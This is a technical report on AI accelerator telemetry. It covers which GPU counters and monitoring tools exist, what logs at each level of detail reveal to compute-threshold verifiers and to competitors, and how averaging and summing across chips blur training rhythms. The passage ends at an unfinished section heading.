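# Coarsening, binning and differential-privacy noise applied to AI chip telemetry

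## What AI chips report and what a verifier needs to know

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for machine learning, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells to data centres or the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. Circuits on the chip measure its power draw, its temperature, how busy its arithmetic units are and how much of its memory a program occupies. Each of these quantities is called a counter. Telemetry is the stream of counter readings that a device sends to a computer elsewhere, and data-centre operators use it mostly to find failing parts, idle machines and poor cooling.

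The same readings could help check claims about AI training. Several laws place duties on companies whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. A verifier, such as a regulator, treaty body or rival state, could compare chip telemetry with what the developer says about the size of a training run. But detailed telemetry also reveals information about the model's design and how well the developer's engineers use their hardware, both of which developers try to keep secret.

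Companies that collect telemetry from phones and PCs face a similar conflict between useful statistics and private detail, and they use a few tools to manage it. Averaging replaces many readings with their mean over a period of time or a group of devices. Binning reports only which of a few ranges a value falls in. Noise is a random amount, of known typical size, that a device or server adds to a value before passing it on. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that such noise limits how much anyone can learn about the exact data from the blurred report. No published system appears to apply differential privacy to AI chip logs for verification, so the evidence for or against doing so comes largely from other devices.

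### What the counters measure

Some counters give a value at one moment, such as power in watts, temperature in degrees or memory in use. Others keep a running total, such as the energy in millijoules that an NVIDIA data-centre chip has consumed since its driver software last loaded. Subtracting the reading at the start of a training run from the reading at the end gives the energy used over the whole run, but not how energy use varied during it. A third kind gives a ratio over a short window, such as the share of clock cycles in which some part of the chip was busy.

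"GPU utilisation" in NVIDIA's basic tools is the share of time in which at least one kernel (a small program that the chip executes, such as a single matrix multiplication) was running. A chip can show 100% on this counter while most of its arithmetic units are idle. A more informative counter measures the share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active. These circuits multiply matrices and do nearly all the arithmetic in training a modern AI model. Separate counters cover the chip's memory interface, its links to neighbouring chips (NVLink, on NVIDIA hardware) and its link to the host computer (PCIe).

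Engineers read these counters in combination. In one example from NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, high memory activity with moderate activity in the processing units suggests that a program spends its time waiting for data. This helps engineers speed up the program, but it also reveals a little about how the program works.

### Three ways of reading them

The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) comes with the driver and provides always-on readings of power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and utilisation. Any monitoring program can query it with almost no effect on the running workload. Splunk's *Configure GPU Monitoring* explains that the command-line tool nvidia-smi runs on top of NVML.

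Operators use Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) to monitor a whole data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes it as a local toolkit that exposes raw health data, for which operators have to build their own dashboards. Besides the basic readings, DCGM offers what NVIDIA calls profiling metrics, including the tensor-core ratios and the bytes that cross each kind of link, and can collect them continuously while customers' programs run.

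Kernel profilers record much more detail. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems records when each kernel starts and stops, and Nsight Compute takes detailed measurements of individual kernels. Nsight Compute may run the same kernel several times, because the hardware cannot collect every counter in one pass. Engineers use these tools on a few training steps to find out which operations take the most time. The tools slow the program and produce a lot of data, so leaving Nsight Compute on for three months would be impractical. Profiler output would give a verifier something close to a transcript of the computation.

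### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

Telemetry from AI chips already leaves the buildings that house them. In NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service, a small program on each server called an agent sends readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The agent gets these readings through DCGM and NVML and does not change settings on the machine. NVIDIA publishes a list of what it collects, with a reason for each item. The table below summarizes the recurring measurements on that list.

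| Group | Examples | NVIDIA's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Power and energy | Power draw, cumulative energy, power limit | Billing, cost accounting, checking power caps |
| Temperature and clocks | Chip and memory temperature, clock speed, time lost to overheating | Managing cooling, explaining slow chips |
| Memory | Total, free, used and reserved memory | Scheduling work, warning before memory runs out |
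| General activity | GPU utilisation, share of cycles with work on the processing units | Capacity planning, performance analysis |
| Arithmetic by type | Share of cycles with tensor cores busy, with separate figures for several number formats | Analysing deep-learning programs, tuning them |
| Traffic | Bytes over NVLink and PCIe, activity of the memory interface | Finding bottlenecks and imbalances |
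| Faults | Memory errors, link errors, driver faults | Repairing or retiring bad parts |

The agent also sends each GPU's serial number, the host's name, its public and private IP addresses, its driver and firmware versions, and the make of its disks. These details rarely change. They are useful for finding a particular chip but reveal little about the program running on it.

The agent exports its readings once a minute by default, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, and an operator can set any interval from one second to 24 hours. It sends inventory every hour and attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the firmware and settings it is running, once a day. The cloud service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to NVIDIA's *Settings*, so the archive would cover the whole of a three-month training run.

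The data is mainly for the customer, who sees the fleet on a dashboard. Customers can also share their data with another organisation. NVIDIA's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* describes one role for the customer's cloud provider, which sees slightly more hardware detail, and a "Viewer" role for anyone else. A customer could presumably give a regulator the Viewer role today. NVIDIA also has its own use for the data. When it announced general availability in May 2026, it said the service would gather "anonymous signals" about faults across all installations to help predict failures.

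None of the documentation describes a step that coarsens the data or adds noise to it. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes an agent that collects readings, evaluates the machine's health and publishes the results. The configuration options include no setting for averaging, rounding or noise. The ratio counters are averages of a sort, since each covers a sampling window, but that is how the chip measures them and is unrelated to secrecy. According to the release notes, NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, version 1.3 cut the figures on dashboard panels from four decimal places to two, which NVIDIA lists among bug fixes to the display. Version 1.6 gave customers access to all the service's data through a programming interface.

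Operators control how much they send. They can leave out measurements altogether or omit whole groups of counters. NVIDIA's sample configurations switch off the profiling group, which holds the tensor-core ratios. Operators can also export less often, but this drops data rather than averaging it. By default, each export covers only the preceding minute, so an agent that exported once a day on otherwise standard settings would send one minute of detail and drop the other 1,439. NVIDIA's *Usage* shows that an operator can first write the readings to a local file to see exactly what would leave the machine, and can withdraw a machine with a single command.

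That freedom made sense for a voluntary product. In December 2025 NVIDIA called the software an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Circumstances changed in November 2026. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies in countries that cannot buy the chips themselves. The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud providers there would have to join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which mostly rent GPU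 capacity to AI developers, to use Fleet Intelligence. The service then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

The purpose is to catch smuggling. NVIDIA describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It did not announce any plan to measure training runs or specify which counters a provider must leave on. A location check needs none of the activity counters. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, said the firm would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Still, the requirement puts an agent that can export minute-by-minute activity data on machines whose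 owners did not choose it, and a verifier of training runs would need much the same data-collection system.

### Compute thresholds

Such a verifier would want to know training scale, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Lawmakers have chosen training scale as a measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. It is a crude proxy for capability because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. A fixed threshold therefore catches weaker models at first and may miss strong ones later.

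The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under rules that began to apply on 2 August 2025, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It counts later fine-tuning along with the original run, so a verifier there would have to add up computation from several periods. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above that size until President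 Trump revoked it in January 2025.

These laws rely mainly on developers to estimate their training compute. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow two methods. A developer can work from the model, using its size and the amount of training data, or from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their average utilisation and the length of the run. The guidelines tolerate an error of 30% in the estimate, so there is little reason to require far greater precision from the chip telemetry a verifier uses. The hardware method is the one a verifier could check with telemetry, without access to the model.

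### What the developer wants to hide

Outsiders can often guess the rough size of a large run from the size of the data centre, so a developer has less reason to hide it than to hide the model's architecture. Architecture includes the number and width of the model's layers, whether it routes each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks, and which number formats it uses. The developer also keeps secret how it divides the work among thousands of chips. Each of these choices may have taken months of experiments, which a competitor who learned them could skip.

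The other secret is compute efficiency, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. It is harder to protect because it is used directly to calculate training scale. Engineers call it model FLOP utilisation, a measure that Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022 with the language model PaLM, for which they reported 46.2%. Meta reported 38 to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. No large run comes near 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. A developer that raises its efficiency from 40% to 50% gets a quarter more training from the same hardware, which can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars at current prices.

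No counter measures compute efficiency directly. The tensor-core ratio comes closest, but it can overstate efficiency. Developers often save memory by having chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The tensor-core ratio includes this repeated work, but model FLOP utilisation does not. A tensor core can also be active in a cycle without working at its full rate. A run with a counter reading of 50% could therefore have an efficiency of 40%.

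### An example run

A single imaginary run will serve to compare the methods of blurring. It uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of NVIDIA's H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training. It achieves 40% efficiency and lasts 90 days. Training scale is the product of these numbers:

- Per second: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 operations.
- Per day, which has 86,400 seconds: 3.5 × 10^24 operations.
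- Over 90 days: 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

The run passes the European threshold of 10^25 operations on its third day and the 10^26 threshold, which the rest of this report uses, on its twenty-ninth. It ends at about 3 × 10^26. If every chip exported one reading a minute, the default in Fleet Intelligence, each counter would yield 129,600 readings per chip and about 13 billion for the whole run, though the legal question is only whether the run passed the threshold.

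Suppose the verifier already knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the dates of the run. At 100% efficiency the run would have performed 7.8 × 10^26 operations, so to show that it exceeded 10^26, the verifier only needs to establish that efficiency was above 13%. The verifier doesn't need to know whether efficiency was 40% or 45%, a difference that would matter a good deal to a competitor.

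However, an exact total would reveal the secret efficiency, because dividing 3.1 × 10^26 by 7.8 × 10^26 gives 40% without any other counter. The architecture is harder to work out this way. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A total of 3.1 × 10^26 operations therefore fits a model with one trillion parameters and 52 trillion tokens or one with two trillion parameters and 26 trillion tokens equally well.

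This example is easy for the verifier because the run ends so far above the threshold. If the developer had stopped after 30 days, the total would have been 1.04 × 10^26, and the run would have crossed the threshold only if its efficiency was above 38.6%. To settle that case from the chips' activity, the verifier would have to distinguish 38.6% efficiency from 40%, which is the detail the developer wants to keep secret.

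## What chip logs reveal at each level of detail

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes the order and layout of a neural network's mathematical operations as "essentially the model architecture". A log therefore reveals more of the architecture when it records more of that order and layout. Most telemetry falls between a profile that lists every matrix multiplication, which records nearly all of it, and a single energy figure for a three-month run, which records none.

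A log's level of detail depends on how often it records data, whether it covers each chip separately or all of them together, and how many counters it includes. For some of a developer's secrets, the risk of exposure depends more on which counters the log includes than on how often the chip reports them.

### Kernel profiles

Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices. AMD's *GEMM analysis in TraceLens*, the documentation for a performance tool, explains how a model's settings determine the shapes of those matrices and the library routines that the chip calls. One setting is the hidden dimension, or width, the number of values the model uses to represent each token inside a layer.

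Multiplying a table of T tokens, each represented by d numbers, by a weight matrix with d rows and f columns takes 2 × T × d × f operations. An observer who knows the operation count and the number of tokens can divide the count by 2 × T to find d × f, the number of weights in the matrix.

A kernel profile can distinguish two language models even when training them takes roughly the same total number of operations. Suppose one model has 80 layers of width 8,192 and the other has 20 layers of width 16,384. In the standard design, a layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, so both models have about 64 billion parameters, and training them on the same text takes roughly the same number of operations. But with 1,000 tokens, multiplying by a square weight matrix takes 1.3 × 10^11 operations in the first model and 5.4 × 10^11 in the second. The pattern of kernels that makes up a layer also repeats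 80 times in the first model's profile and 20 times in the second's.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to check claims about a model's size. A customer who pays for a large model in the cloud cannot see whether the provider is running a smaller, cheaper one. Wave collects performance counters for each kernel with Nsight Compute and identifies the model sizes consistent with them.

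The project's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, shows how the method works. An introductory experiment on an NVIDIA 5080 measures how the operation counts of matrix-multiplication kernels change with a Llama model's width and number of layers. Another compares the bytes the chip loads for part of the attention mechanism with the theoretical figure. The byte count is informative because the chip has to read every weight in a matrix to generate a single token. At a width of 4,096 and two bytes per weight, the three matrices would total about 100 megabytes.

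In the main test, the provider claims that its model has at least a certain size, and the software looks for a smaller model that would also fit the counters. If the claim is true, the software should find none. The researchers ran this test on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models with three kinds of GPU, including the H100, and set the claimed minimum at 0.75 and then 1.25 times the real size. A second test checks claims about a maximum size with the same margins. To pass, the method has to detect a size difference of about 25%, which would give a competitor only a rough estimate but would be enough to catch many model substitutions.

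Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, report that Wave uses 24 counters per kernel and identifies families of inference workload (finished models answering requests) with 87 to 93% accuracy. They put its overhead at 1,200 to 5,300%, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. Even at the low end, the 90-day example run would take more than three years.

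The profiling overhead does little to protect the developer. A training run repeats almost the same sequence of operations at every step, perhaps a million times, so an observer who wants the architecture needs to profile only one step. If a step normally takes six seconds, even the worst slowdown stretches it to about five and a half minutes. In large runs, developers often split each layer across several chips, so one chip's profile gives only the size of its slice, and the observer also has to find out how many slices there are.

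Security researchers have used the same kind of data to detect tampering. *ShadowScope* (2025) treats performance counters as side-channel signals, which are physical or timing traces that a computation leaves besides its intended output. It builds on a method that compares a kernel's behaviour with a trusted reference from earlier runs. The comparison works only if different kernels leave recognisably different traces. A competitor with a good collection of reference traces could use those differences to identify the kernels in someone else's log.

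### One reading a second

Rahman and Tajdari studied how much monitoring could reveal without a profiler. They recorded nine NVML counters once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction.

The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, for models ranging from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. Another 352 were inference runs, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

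The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. Some features were averages and ranges. Others measured how closely a reading resembled those a few seconds earlier, or how regularly the power draw rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not training.

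The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs it had not seen before. It missed about 1% of the windows from AI training and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. If that 3% rate held in a data centre where 100,000 chips ran only inference, the classifier would flag some 3,000 of them at any moment, so a verifier would have to combine many windows before accusing anyone. Some of the training runs were deliberately disguised. The classifier averaged 92.2% on kinds of disguise that were absent from its own training data, and about 43% on the hardest of them.

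Window length made little difference to the classifier's accuracy, which was 98.15% with 5-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% for every length from 15 seconds to two minutes. The reporting rate stayed the same throughout, so a two-minute window still contained 120 readings of each counter, and the result does not show that coarse telemetry would work equally well. Rahman and Tajdari leave other sampling rates to future work.

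The sampling rate probably matters, because the version of the classifier meant for practical use relies partly on patterns over time. It first uses every feature, including the absolute levels of power and memory, to decide whether the chip is doing machine learning at all. It then separates training from inference using the shape of the signal over time and how regularly the pattern repeats. The researchers excluded absolute levels from this second step partly so that the classifier would not simply memorise how much power particular models draw on particular chips.

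Levels alone are also a poor guide to whether a chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated the arithmetic intensity of each, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the intensity fell within the range typical of training, so an observer with only that figure would often confuse training with other work.

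Training gives a chip's power use a distinctive rhythm. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, exchange results and update the model. Power tends to dip while chips wait for one another, and in a large run this cycle can repeat every few seconds for weeks. The load on a chip serving a chatbot rises and falls with customers' requests.

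Rahman and Tajdari also point to a physical difference between training and inference that no developer can remove. The backward part of a training step takes about twice as much computation as the forward part, so training on a token takes about three times as much as running inference on it. They expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to defeat other features. But their argument is about energy per token, and none of the nine counters measures tokens. A daily energy total therefore would not distinguish a chip that trained on a million tokens from one that ran inference on roughly three million.

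### What the rhythm reveals about the model

The length of a training step is also useful to competitors. Suppose power in the example run dips every six seconds, once per step. The run performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so each step takes 2.4 × 10^20 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens per step is about 4 × 10^19. That fits a model with one trillion parameters and 40 million tokens per step, or one with two trillion parameters and 20 million tokens.

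This still does not determine the model's size, but it narrows the possibilities, because an experienced engineer has some idea of how many tokens a sensible developer would put in one step. The total for the whole run does not narrow them in this way. One-second readings cannot resolve a cycle shorter than two seconds, so this estimate would fail for a run with very quick steps. Rahman and Tajdari did not attempt such an estimate, and real power data would be messier than a clean dip every six seconds.

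The classifier was at least 99% accurate on undisguised workloads when it was trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth. A verifier could therefore develop a classifier on its own chips and apply it to chip models it had never sampled. A competitor could presumably do the same with a classifier trained to detect something else.

The largest machine in these experiments had eight GPUs, compared with 100,000 in the example run. Rahman and Tajdari think training across many machines will remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. They say their classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic produced by one common way of splitting a model between chips. Their nine counters include PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have detected this indirectly. If it did, even basic counters carry some information about how a developer divides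 the work. The results also depend on hardware that prevents the chip's owner from forging the readings.

### Averages over a whole job

Scientific computing centres keep logs that are coarser in time but cover more counters. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Austin and colleagues studied the March 2025 logs from Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory. Its GPU section has 1,792 machines with four NVIDIA A100s each. DCGM sampled the counters every ten seconds, and users could not change the rate. The raw readings did not identify the job that produced them, so the researchers matched them with the scheduler's records of which job ran where and when, which gave them data on 75,703 jobs.

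They wanted to know, among other things, whether each job was compute-bound or memory-bound. A compute-bound program runs as fast as the arithmetic units allow, while a memory-bound program spends much of its time waiting for data. Two activity ratios are enough to tell which is which:

1. Multiply the chip's peak arithmetic rate by the share of cycles in which the relevant arithmetic units were active. This estimates operations per second.
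2. Multiply its peak memory bandwidth by the share of cycles in which the memory was active. This estimates bytes per second.
3. Divide the first result by the second to get arithmetic intensity.
4. Compare that with the chip's balance point, its peak arithmetic rate divided by its peak bandwidth. A program above the balance point is compute-bound, and one below it is memory-bound.

An H100 can move about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so a chip like those in the example run has a balance point of roughly 300 operations per byte. If its tensor cores were active in 50% of cycles and its memory in 40%, the estimate is 5 × 10^14 operations and 1.34 × 10^12 bytes per second, or about 370 operations per byte. This is above the balance point, so the run is compute-bound. A competitor who learned this would know that faster memory would not have helped the developer much.

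On Perlmutter, 81% of jobs were memory-bound. This is weak evidence about AI training, since the machine mostly runs scientific simulations and 44% of its jobs used only 64-bit arithmetic, a high-precision format that AI developers rarely need. The method is more relevant. Cankur and colleagues labelled each ten-second sample and gave each job its majority label, but an observer could get a similar answer from two averages over the whole job, without knowing how activity changed during it.

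Slower reporting also does almost nothing to hide a job's number formats. The researchers identified the formats by checking whether the average activity of each type of arithmetic unit exceeded a small threshold, and an average over 90 days would work as well as one over an hour. A developer who wants to hide its formats has to blur the counters for each format or leave them out, as NVIDIA's sample configurations do.

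Leaving out a counter may not remove all of its information, because counters are often correlated. Across the Perlmutter jobs, average GPU utilisation had a rank correlation of 0.78 with power and 0.77 with temperature, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the jobs. An observer with only temperature data can still make a fair guess at which jobs kept their chips busy.

Logs for individual chips add information about how a job divides its work. Cankur and colleagues measure this by comparing the chips' total activity with the total if every chip were as busy as the busiest one. If three chips average 80% and a fourth averages 40%, the total is 280 out of a possible 320, so the imbalance is 12.5%. They found that 12% of four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs. In a large training run, a lasting difference between groups of chips could show that the developer had given them different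 parts of the model, but a sum over all the chips would hide that difference.

The Perlmutter data gives some reason for caution about using energy to measure training scale. Memory-bound jobs tended to use more energy than compute-bound jobs with the same number of GPU-hours, so energy does not translate directly into the amount of arithmetic done. The researchers link the difference to the large amount of energy needed to move data. Idle time may also explain some of it. In the typical compute-bound job, the least steady GPU averaged 11% of its own peak utilisation, compared with 47% in the typical memory-bound job. AI developers keep their chips much busier than that, so the energy gap between the two types of job could be quite different in a training run.

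### Inferences by level of detail

The table lists what a verifier can learn from logs at each level of detail and what a competitor could learn from them. A finer log also contains everything in the rows below it, if it covers the same counters and period.

| Detail in the log | Use to a verifier | What a competitor could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Every kernel | Checking a claim about the model's size | Sizes of matrices, width, number of layers, order of operations |
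| One reading a second, per chip | Telling training from inference and other work | Length of a training step, if it is more than about two seconds |
| One reading every ten seconds, per chip | Measuring the activity of each job | Peak memory use, how evenly the work is spread, short pauses |
| One reading a minute, per chip | Confirming when a run started and stopped | Longer interruptions, restarts, changes of settings during the run |
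| Daily totals for all chips | Finding the day on which a run passed a threshold | Day-to-day changes in efficiency |
| One total for the whole run | Checking whether the run passed a threshold | Average efficiency, if the number of chips and the dates are known |

Some rows have stronger evidence than others. Xu and colleagues support the first row, Rahman and Tajdari support the verifier's side of the second, and Cankur and colleagues support most of the third. The competitor's side of the second row and the other three rows follow from what the counters measure. Number formats and the balance between computation and memory can show up at any level of detail, even in the final total, if the log includes the right counters, so they have no row of their own.

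A verifier needs different levels of detail to answer its two main questions. A total is enough to show how much computation the chips did, but showing that the computation was training takes readings every second or so, at least with the methods researchers have tested.

### Is telemetry private if it never touches the weights?

Rahman and Tajdari call their telemetry "privacy-preserving" and "content-agnostic" because the counters register physical effects of a computation without access to the model's weights (its trained parameters), the training data, the program's logic or the hyperparameters (settings such as the number of tokens per step). This is an advantage over inspecting the program, since a developer has most to lose if someone copies the weights, and a log of temperatures does not contain them.

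But "content-agnostic" describes what the monitor reads, and a developer also cares about what someone can infer from the readings. Electricity meter readings can show when a house's owners are on holiday, even though the meter measures only energy use. Similarly, a monitor without access to the number of tokens per step can still record a power signal that helps an observer estimate it. Telemetry is non-revealing only if such estimates fail, and a list of the data the monitor doesn't read is not enough to show that they do.

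Wave's full title describes "privacy-preserving model oversight" through "architecture observation", so the method can hardly keep the architecture private. It may suit a customer who wants to check a cloud provider without seeing its weights, but not a developer who wants to hide the architecture from the verifier.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is about proving that a provider runs the model it advertises, sets a stricter standard. Besides the weights, the proof must hide the number of layers, the width, the number format, and whether and how the model routes text to specialised sub-networks. Kernel profiles fail this test. Job averages also fail if they include counters for each number format. It is unknown whether the nine NVML counters, read once a second, would pass. Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a classifier could recognise training from that data, but not what else it could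 learn.

In 2022 Maia and colleagues showed that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable reveals the structure of the neural network running on it. That field depends on the current flowing to the chip, as does the power counter in NVML, which suggests that logging only power offers little protection by itself. A magnetic sensor can follow the current from one operation to the next, whereas a counter read once a second blends thousands of operations together. If NVML logs do keep the architecture secret, it is probably because the readings are so infrequent.

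Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by training models of many different widths and depths, recording the usual counters, and checking whether a classifier can recover each model's width and depth from them. They could start with the workloads whose source code Rahman and Tajdari have released. Until someone does this, there is no solid basis for a developer to assume, or a verifier to promise, that second-by-second telemetry is harmless.

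A verifier may not need detailed logs from every chip. If a developer openly declares a training run, nobody has to prove that those chips were training, and totals are enough to check the run's scale. The verifier would want finer logs mainly from the developer's other chips, to check that machines supposedly serving customers were not adding to the run.

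## Averaging over time and across chips

The simplest way to blur a log is to average it. The chip's software divides time into windows of equal length W, such as an hour, and reports the mean of its readings in each window. For quantities that add up, such as energy or bytes, a total for each window carries the same information, because dividing it by W gives the mean. Readings can also be averaged across chips, so that the verifier receives one figure for a whole cluster. In the example run, hourly averages over all 100,000 chips would reduce each counter from about 13 billion readings to 2,160.

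### Averages and samples

A chip that sends one reading an hour and discards the rest is sampling, not averaging, so each reading it sends keeps the full detail of that moment.

Infrequent sampling makes a fast cycle look slower but does not remove it. Suppose a chip's power rises and falls once in every 11-second training step, and the log contains one instantaneous reading a minute. Between two readings the power goes through five full cycles and 5/11 of another, so successive readings fall at different points in the cycle. The log then shows a slower swing of the same size that repeats every 2 minutes and 12 seconds, an effect called aliasing. An observer cannot read the step length directly from the log, but only certain lengths would produce that pattern, including 9.3, 10.8, 11 and 13.2 seconds.

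Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter at the entrance to a data centre and wrote software to find the rhythm of training in its readings. At two readings a second, the meter was too slow to record half of their range of training rhythms directly, but the software still detected nearly every run because aliasing moved those rhythms into the range it searched. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

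Sampling leaks even more information in a large cluster. If each of 100,000 chips sends one reading an hour, at staggered times, the verifier receives about 28 readings a second. The chips in a training run work in step, so their readings follow the same pattern over time, and an observer with the timestamps could reconstruct it despite some variation between chips.

Real power sensors both average and sample. NVIDIA's documentation describes the default reading on recent GPUs as a one-second average. Since 2023, NVIDIA's software has also offered instantaneous readings, which change about ten times a second according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). Yang, Adámek and Armour (*Part-time Power Measurements*, 2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found that the sensor on the A100 and H100 measures power during only 25% of the running time. The chip's power can be quite different during the other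 75%. Over a long run, the measured quarter is probably typical of the rest, but a verifier should compare the sensor with an external meter before relying on its totals.

### How quickly a rhythm disappears

Suppose a chip's power swings above and below its mean by an amount A, f times a second, in a smooth wave. Averaging over a window of W seconds leaves a wave of the same frequency with a smaller swing:

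A × |sin(πfW)| / (πfW), which is at most A / (πfW).

Each full cycle inside the window cancels out, since power is above the mean for as long as it is below it. Only the unfinished cycle at the end can shift the average, and its effect is spread over the whole window. Doubling the window therefore halves the largest possible shift.

For training steps of ten seconds, f is 0.1. With an hourly window, πfW is about 1,131, so less than 0.1% of the swing survives. If the power rose and fell by 100 watts, the training steps would make the hourly averages vary by at most 0.09 watts. An hour contains exactly 360 ten-second steps, so in theory the swing would cancel completely, but real steps vary in length, so the upper limit is a safer guide.

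| Window | Most that survives, one-second steps | Most that survives, ten-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.2% | 32% |
| 1 minute | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| 1 hour | 0.009% | 0.09% |
| 1 day | 0.0004% | 0.004% |

Actual power draw looks more like a series of blocks than a smooth wave. Such a pattern is a sum of smooth waves at f, 2f, 3f and so on, and averaging shrinks the faster ones more. The same applies to activity within a step. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 cycles a second during the high-power part of some training cycles. Even a one-second average would shrink these by at least 93%.

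In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, training steps lasted about a second. Their software detected 94% of training runs from five-minute recordings when each reading was averaged over half a second, and 32% when each was averaged over a full second. A one-minute averaging window is therefore long for steps of that length.

### What remains in the average

Averaging does not change a total. If a chip uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours in a day, the energy calculated from its 24 hourly power averages is also 16.8 kilowatt-hours, and its mean power over the day is 700 watts whatever the averaging window. Averaging also preserves mean utilisation, mean memory traffic and the mean activity of each kind of arithmetic unit.

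Compute efficiency is an average, so averaging hourly, daily or over 90 days doesn't change a run's overall efficiency of 40%. Longer windows can't keep that figure secret from anyone who can calculate it from totals, and can only hide how efficiency varied during the run. If the developer's engineers found an improvement on day 30 that raised efficiency from 38% to 42%, daily averages would show the increase, but a single average for the run would not.

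Long interruptions also remain visible in hourly averages. Suppose a chip drops from 700 watts to 100 watts for 20 minutes while engineers restart the run. The average for that hour falls to 500 watts, a noticeable change, although a full hour at 500 watts would give the same figure. The restart lowers the daily average by only about 8 watts.

Short interruptions are harder to pick out. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power demand of AI clusters, reports that large clusters can shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second. This happens every few seconds at the end of a training step, and every few minutes when the run saves a copy of the model, restarts or waits for a faulty part. An hourly average hides the frequent drops, but the long ones still leave traces.

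### Summing over chips

Summing over a cluster hides differences between chips, including lasting ones that averaging each chip over time would leave in the log. It does much less to hide the training rhythm. If 100,000 chips each draw 600 watts on average, with a swing of 100 watts either way, their total draw averages 60 megawatts. If they run unrelated jobs, most of the ups and downs cancel, so the fluctuations in the total grow only with the square root of the number of chips, reaching about 0.03 megawatts. If the power draw of all the chips rises and falls together, the total swings by 10 megawatts either way, and the rhythm is as strong relative to the mean as it was on one chip.

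Large training runs are close to the latter case because their chips work in step, and the effect reaches the electricity grid. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, cite grid monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle a second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a cycle that repeated about every 2.5 seconds in a year of grid measurements by the US utility Dominion. Engineers first mistook the cycle for a stability problem. The review also notes that a chip's power supply smooths changes over roughly 50 milliseconds, which would blur individual operations at the site's meter but leave a training step of several seconds almost unchanged.

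Adding other jobs to the total doesn't help much either. In one test, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main training run's share of the site's AI power from 90% to as little as 20% and gave the rest to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The software still detected the main run every time. A developer who wants to hide the length of its training steps therefore needs to average over time. Summing over chips mainly hides differences between chips.

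### Evidence from electricity meters

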